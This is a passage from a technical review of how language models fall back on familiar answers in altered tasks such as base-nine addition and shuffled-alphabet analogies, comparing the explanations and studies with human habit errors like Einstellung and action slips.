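A model may also lean toward an answer before it reasons. To measure this, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, made models skip their reasoning and answer immediately. They collected 64 immediate answers to each question and compared them with the answer the same model gave after normal reasoning. The questions covered letter counting, logic and AIME problems, and the models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

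R1's immediate answers were often wrong, and reasoning usually corrected them. On letter counting with Chinese prompts, its immediate answers were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%. On AIME 2024, reasoning raised accuracy from 3.3% to 76.7%. Written reasoning can therefore overturn a strong first guess, at least when the question is ordinary and the guess is not a well-known answer.

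The wrong guesses did make the reasoning longer. In one example, R1 first guessed 2, reasoned its way to the correct answer of 3, and then kept rechecking. When Dang and colleagues split the questions into halves by how far the guess was from the final answer, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. The models took about the same time to reach their first answer in both halves, and most of the extra length came afterwards, when they were checking it. This suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to harder questions producing both worse guesses and longer reasoning.

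To test the cause, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the smaller model had produced its first answer. The text after that point was 31% to 54% shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They argue that the model kept returning to the question, which revived its guess. A simpler explanation is that a model has less to check once the question is gone, whether or not it had a guess. That explanation fits less easily with their other experiment, in which they trained the model to hold particular guesses. Wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning, while correct ones shortened it.

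None of these questions had an altered condition, so the study doesn't show that early guesses cause intrusions. But if a model's first guess at an altered puzzle were the stock answer, the same pull could lead it to doubt a correct result, as in the example with −1 and 20. Researchers could test this by collecting immediate answers to base-nine sums and checking whether a base-ten guess predicts longer reasoning or a final answer of 89. Deleting the question wouldn't help with such sums, because it would also delete the instruction to work in base nine.

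Written steps are also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Dang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models wrote explanations for answers they had already chosen. The reasoning about temporarily infertile rabbits may have led to the Fibonacci answer, or it may have justified an answer the model already favoured. It is impossible to tell which from the text alone, but cutting the reasoning short can help. Qwen3-32B scored better on altered problems when its reasoning was cut off after 2,000 tokens, which suggests that the later reasoning caused some of the errors.

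## Whether the familiar answer reveals a stored routine

When a model answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base nine, this intrusion error can be good evidence that something in the model works only in base ten. But it can be poor evidence that the model has no general procedure for addition, or anything else that could have used the base-nine instruction, because several other explanations would also account for the answer.

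### Six explanations of the same error

The model may have only a fixed routine that adds in base ten whatever the prompt says. It may have a procedure that can add in different bases but leave the base at ten (an unset base). It may work out the ordinary sum and then fail to adjust it (a failed correction). The base-nine instruction may have no effect (a missed instruction), or it may have some effect but be outweighed by what people usually mean by such a sum (an overruled instruction). Finally, base-nine addition may be harder, so that a model with a sound method makes more errors, a few of which happen to equal the base-ten sum (a harder variant).

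The table sets out what each explanation implies. These are deductions, and no single study has tested all of them.

| Explanation | Wrong answers | A more common variant | Solved examples in the prompt | Removing parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | Base-ten sums | Helps only if the model has learned a separate routine for it | Slow gains, as the examples supply new digit sums | Removing the routine ruins base-ten addition and stops the 89s |
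| Unset base | Base-ten sums, with every column in the same base | Helps a little, as a clearer cue | A jump after one or two examples, in any base | Removing the adding parts harms every base |
| Failed correction | Base-ten sums and half-corrected ones | Helps if the model has practised that correction | Larger gains for simpler corrections | Removing the correction leaves the ordinary sum |
| Missed instruction | Base-ten sums, and failures on the comprehension check | Helps if the name of the rule is familiar | Large gains, since examples show the rule another way | Removing the parts that read the instruction changes nothing |
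| Overruled instruction | Familiar answers, sometimes with a written excuse | Helps, since the request seems more plausible | Large gains, since examples show that the request is serious | Removing the parts that favour the usual reading brings out the right answer |
| Harder variant | Scattered slips, few of them base-ten sums | Helps through practice | Moderate gains | Accuracy falls in both bases, with no return to base-ten sums |

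A model can fit different rows in different bases. It may have a separate routine for base eight but only an unreliable correction for base nine.

### A fixed routine or an unset base

A fixed routine and Algorithm A with b left at 10 give the same base-ten sum for every pair of numbers. Even an intrusion share of 100% would fit both, so researchers need a different kind of observation to tell them apart.

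If the model already has a general procedure and only needs the right base, a single solved sum should be enough, and it should work about equally well in every base. But one example nearly removed GPT-4's errors in base eight, helped only a little in base nine, and lowered its accuracy in bases 11 and 16. The example in base eight therefore more likely brought out a routine for that base than a procedure for any base.

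Another test is transfer between bases. Researchers could train a model on base-nine sums until it is reliable, then test it in base seven or base thirteen. If the model learned to set b, it should improve in all of these bases, but if it learned a separate base-nine routine, it should improve only in base nine. The training experiments in *MatheMagic* found little transfer between altered rules, but those rules, such as reversing the digits and swapping operators, do not share a single setting as number bases do.

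The most direct test would change the base inside the network. If part of the internal state holds the base, researchers could copy that part from a run on a base-eight prompt into a run on a base-nine prompt. The model should then answer 111, the correct sum in base eight, instead of 100. A fixed routine doesn't take the base as an input, so the copied value wouldn't change its answer. The small networks that Darade and Thorat trained to convert numbers show that a transformer can use the base as an input. But those networks were trained on 29 different bases, and a model trained on ordinary text may not do the same.

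When Ye and colleagues disabled six attention heads in Gemma 2 9B, the model went back to ordinary sums. That fits a failed correction, but it would also fit a parameterized procedure if the heads delivered the setting, since a procedure with no setting might fall back on its usual one. Two other results from the same study favour the correction. The outputs of these heads and three weaker ones also raised the answer on a prompt that contained no addition, so they seem to change a number that is already there. And on some base-eight sums, Gemma adjusted the tens digit but not the units digit, which a single procedure with one value of b would not do.

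### What the main findings favour

Most of the findings so far fit one or two of the explanations better than the rest.

- GPT-4 scored far higher in base eight than in base nine without worked steps, which suggests separate routines for common bases, since 90% on the base-nine comprehension check makes a missed instruction unlikely.
- Gemma's base-eight errors fit a failed correction, because the ordinary sum remains when researchers remove the heads that adjust it.
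- Qwen2.5 72B reverted to standard arithmetic less often as the examples accumulated, so it had some alternative to a fixed routine, though the examples could have supplied a correction as easily as a value for a general procedure.
- GPT-4 decoded alphabet shifts of 1, 3 and 13 much better than all others, which points to stored routines for those shifts, even though its printed errors are not familiar answers.
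- GPT-4 drew an unturned house but moved a line correctly in the same picture, which rules out a missed instruction and leaves a fixed routine for houses or a transformation that it couldn't carry out on a complex shape.
- GPT-4 placed some objects by the changed compass directions and others by the usual ones, which fits a failed correction better than an unset base.
- Larger models chose the ordinary first digit of π more often after a prompt had redefined it, which fits an overruled instruction, although these models answered without explaining themselves.
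- The reasoning model that decided infertile rabbits must be only temporarily infertile shows an overruled instruction almost in so many words.
- Models seldom returned the original answer to a reversed mathematics problem, so most of those errors fit a harder variant.
- Models that counted four legs on a five-legged animal may have missed the changed condition, since no instruction mentioned the extra leg.

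A fixed routine with no other method available is the best explanation for very few of these results. The strongest case is probably Claude's near-zero score in base nine, but Claude also did poorly on the comprehension check, so a missed instruction would explain the score equally well.

### Default and variant performance move together

Wu and colleagues found that models that do better on the default task usually do better on its variant too. They concluded that ordinary tests remain useful, and they did not claim that models only recite.

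Models' performance on the ordinary and altered versions of a task tended to rise and fall together. Longer sums lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base ten and in the other bases. Notes later in a melody were harder to name in both the usual key and an unusual one. In the card game SET, GPT-4 saw two cards, one card or none and had to complete the group. It did worse when it had more cards to find, under both the ordinary and the altered rule. GPT-4 handled the same chord types best on a normally tuned instrument and a retuned one. On most tasks, the models that did best on the default version also did best on the variant.

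Wu and colleagues take the correlation as a sign of some reasoning that carries over between conditions. They say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that the correlations need not be causal. The caution is justified, because the scores would also correlate if the model worked out the ordinary sum and then sometimes failed to adjust it. Its accuracy on the variant would then equal its accuracy on the default task multiplied by the chance that the adjustment succeeds. Anything that made the ordinary sum harder would lower both scores, even if the model had no general procedure.

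GPT-4's addition scores give a rough check. Its base-nine accuracy was 39% of its base-ten accuracy for two-digit numbers, 37% for three digits and 18% for four. If the adjustment were one step of constant difficulty, these ratios would stay level. A correction with more carries to handle would produce the fall at four digits, but so would a general column method that is weak on base-nine digit facts. The correlation shows that the two tasks share something, but not whether it is a general method or the ordinary answer.

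On retuned guitars and ukuleles, GPT-4's performance generally declined as the tuning moved further from standard, except for the popular tuning that lowers only the bottom string to D. This suggests that the model may have been correcting a familiar answer, since a procedure that takes the tuning as an input should work equally well at any distance from standard. Gemma also did worse with larger offsets, though among number bases, closeness to ten did not help.

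The correlation had exceptions. On compass directions, GPT-4 was the most accurate model under the default condition but lost more accuracy than PaLM-2 when the directions changed. Wu and colleagues suggest this may reflect differences in the models' training data.

The researchers also concede that their tests can overestimate general ability. Changing the number base alters the whole calculation, but a model can undo some more superficial changes. Suppose a model has memorised a logic problem about dogs, and the variant replaces every "dogs" with "headphones". The model could swap the word back, recall the old answer, and appear to have reasoned from strange premises. They found no good way to prevent this in the logic task, which may explain why models did relatively well on its variant.

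### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have disagreed over whether models that fail on an altered task lack general reasoning or only a minor skill that the altered task requires. The argument concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

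In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and they argued that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that such an ability should not depend on the order of the alphabet. They tested GPT-3 and people with a shuffled alphabet and with larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

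The familiar answer is easy to define in such a test if only a few letters move. If b and u trade places, the alphabet runs a u c d … s t b v. If i j k l becomes i j k m, q r s t should become q r s b. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet will give the familiar answer, q r s u.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the larger test. They made seven alphabets for each number of moved letters (2, 5, 10 or 20), and others made of symbols. Every prompt included the alphabet. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 263 people, who attempted 14 each. The simplest problems looked like those above, and harder ones had as many as three complications, such as a reversed or longer string. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

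| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

GPT-3's score with one complication leaves out the symbol alphabets, as do all the scores with two or three.

The contrast was clearest on the simplest problems, where people did about equally well with every alphabet but the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, both people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet, so those problems can't reveal a loss of accuracy from changing it.

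Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. For letters that had moved or had a moved neighbour, GPT-4 gave the correct next letter 100% of the time and the correct previous letter 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models understood the altered order but often lacked general, robust reasoning and relied on narrower procedures. They added that the models may still have some ability to reason abstractly.

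Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. A failure might therefore not be evidence about a model's ability to reason by analogy.

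They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. On a fully shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the puzzles, while the version with code did about as well as people. The prompt included no instruction to write code and no hint that positions mattered, but the system usually wrote a short program to look up each letter's position. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the systems. Chain of thought helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below people. GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, for distances of up to two places in either direction.

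In a 2024 preprint with the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu report that GPT-4 with code did almost equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that they had just made up, so it had probably not memorised the published problems. In one group of ten problems, it had to extend a sequence by two places. It got nine wrong, and the one it got right was the only one where it used code to measure the gap.

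### Counting, converting and reasoning

The two sides gave GPT-4 different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly in one study and failed to measure distances between letters in the other. To find the next letter, a model only has to locate a letter in the printed list and read the one after it, whereas measuring a distance requires counting. The studies also used different versions of GPT-4, and Webb and colleagues shuffled the whole alphabet.

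Lewis and Mitchell argue that solvers don't need to know letters' positions, because they can see that one letter follows another in a shuffled alphabet without working out that, say, b is the sixth. This objection is strong for problems with steps of one place. Even if a puzzle needed five separate look-ups and GPT-4 got each right 97% of the time, it would get all five right 86% of the time, far above its actual 45%. The reply by Webb and colleagues is more convincing for problems with steps of two places, which do need something like counting.

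GPT-4's success with code can also be interpreted in two ways. The program turned the letters into numbers in their usual order, so the model could solve the puzzle in a familiar form. Webb and colleagues accept this and argue that it is a strength, since people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones. That is a fair defence of the model's intelligence, but the method resembles solving a base-nine sum by converting it to base ten. The result shows that GPT-4 could find a correct route to the answer, but not that its method for analogies takes the alphabet as an input.

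In the preprint, the conversion stopped helping on problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter. GPT-4 with code got all 20 of these wrong, though it solved 70 of the 120 problems overall. In 16 of the 20, however, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. A sorting problem can be ambiguous in the same way. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. A solver who applies the swap to the next string will be marked wrong even if they understood the alphabet.

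Few of either model's errors look like intrusions of the familiar answer. Lewis and Mitchell hand-sorted about 160 wrong answers from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4. One category, with 31% of GPT-3's errors and 33% of GPT-4's, includes using the ordinary alphabet, but also reversing the string, adding two letters and repeating the question. Intrusions therefore made up at most about a third of the errors in these samples, and probably far less. The largest category for both models consists of wrong answers for which Lewis and Mitchell could find no clear cause. Most of the failures are therefore consistent with the altered task simply being harder, and they would be weak evidence of a stored routine even if counting had played no part in them.

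Counting explains less of another result from Lewis and Mitchell. They gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one missing cell, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern. In the original puzzles, the missing cell is always the last. Moving it to a random place lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the originals and 77.1% with the cell moved. GPT-4 still scored 79.2% when symbols replaced the digits. It could also say where the missing cell was in nine out of nine trials, so it had taken in the change. A plausible reason for the drop is that a model can fill in the last cell by continuing the text, its most practised skill, but needs a different approach when the missing cell is elsewhere. That would be a routine tied to the usual layout, although no single familiar answer would identify it.

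Models' internal workings suggest that general methods can exist alongside such habits. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) reports attention heads that replace words or letters with abstract variables according to the relations among them. Later heads continue the pattern over these variables, and still later ones look up the word or letter that the predicted variable stands for. This is evidence of a method that is general in x, the input, but it does not show whether the method can also take a changed condition, such as a new alphabet, as an input.

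All the models in this dispute date from early 2024 or before, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained for extended reasoning. The models' scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the question of how to interpret a failure hasn't changed.

### Habit errors in people

People also give familiar responses where they don't fit. In a doctoral thesis published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Many people keep using the long method, a tendency known by the German word Einstellung, or mental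 set. Binz and Schulz (2021) note that Luchins also studied whether telling people to pay more attention changed this tendency.

In these problems the habitual method gives a correct answer, so using it is inefficient but not an intrusion error. When the long method fails, a person who uses it makes the same kind of error as a model that answers 89. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for example, only 28 − 3 works, and the long method gives 42.

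Practice appears to strengthen the habit. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 problems of the first kind and found that their flexibility on later problems fell linearly with the amount of practice. Luchins had reported informally that extra practice made no difference. The trend resembles the way more common conditions influence language models more strongly. Psychology Software Tools, a company that makes software for experiments, quotes a later paper in which Luchins and a co-author reported that attempts to prevent or weaken the habit had mostly failed.

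Luchins's participants could subtract 3 from 23, but they failed to use this simpler method. Their habit shows which method came to mind first, but it doesn't show what else a person can do.

Everyday slips support the same point. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as an unintended action. In his theory, people store sequences of actions as schemas, each with triggering conditions and a level of activation. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a capture slip as an absent-minded switch to a similar sequence that the person has used more often or learned better. One example is driving halfway to your old workplace on the first day of a new job, even though you know the new route or could follow directions to it. Mempowered, a website about memory, adds that such intrusions are more likely when people are distracted or have just departed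 from a routine.

Norman's categories also separate two causes of the same wrong answer. Norman places capture errors, in which the person forms the right intention but a stronger habit takes over, under faulty activation. Mode errors, which are actions suited to a situation other than the actual one, fall under faulty intentions. Someone who mistakes a base-nine sum for an ordinary one makes something like a mode error, while someone who starts in base nine and drifts into base ten makes a capture error. Both write 89, so an observer would have to ask them or watch them work to tell which error it was.

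There is less evidence on whether people make these errors in the tasks given to models. Wu and colleagues tested no people, and there seems to be no available study that counts people's base-ten answers to base-nine sums. The nearest substitute is the puzzles with shuffled alphabets, since most adults know the alphabet as well as they know base-ten addition. On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, and Lewis and Mitchell report that very few made the models' typical mistakes, which included using the ordinary alphabet. In the riddle experiment, people did better on altered riddles than on genuine ones.

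These comparisons favour people partly because people had more time. Lewis and Mitchell expected their participants to take 20 to 30 minutes over 14 problems, long enough to check each letter against the printed alphabet, while the models had to answer at once. A fairer test would put people under time pressure or let the models work through the steps. Webb and colleagues let the models use chain of thought, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wu and colleagues suggest that solved examples may also act like extra time for a model doing addition.

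Human slips therefore suggest that a model, like a person, can have a general method and still give the habitual answer, so an intrusion error alone can't show that the method is missing. But they give much less reason to discount the error when a model keeps making it. A driver who sets off for his old workplace usually notices and turns round, and we believe he knows the new route because he gets there on other days. GPT-4 gave similar evidence in base eight after one solved example, but in base nine it still made many errors after sixteen.
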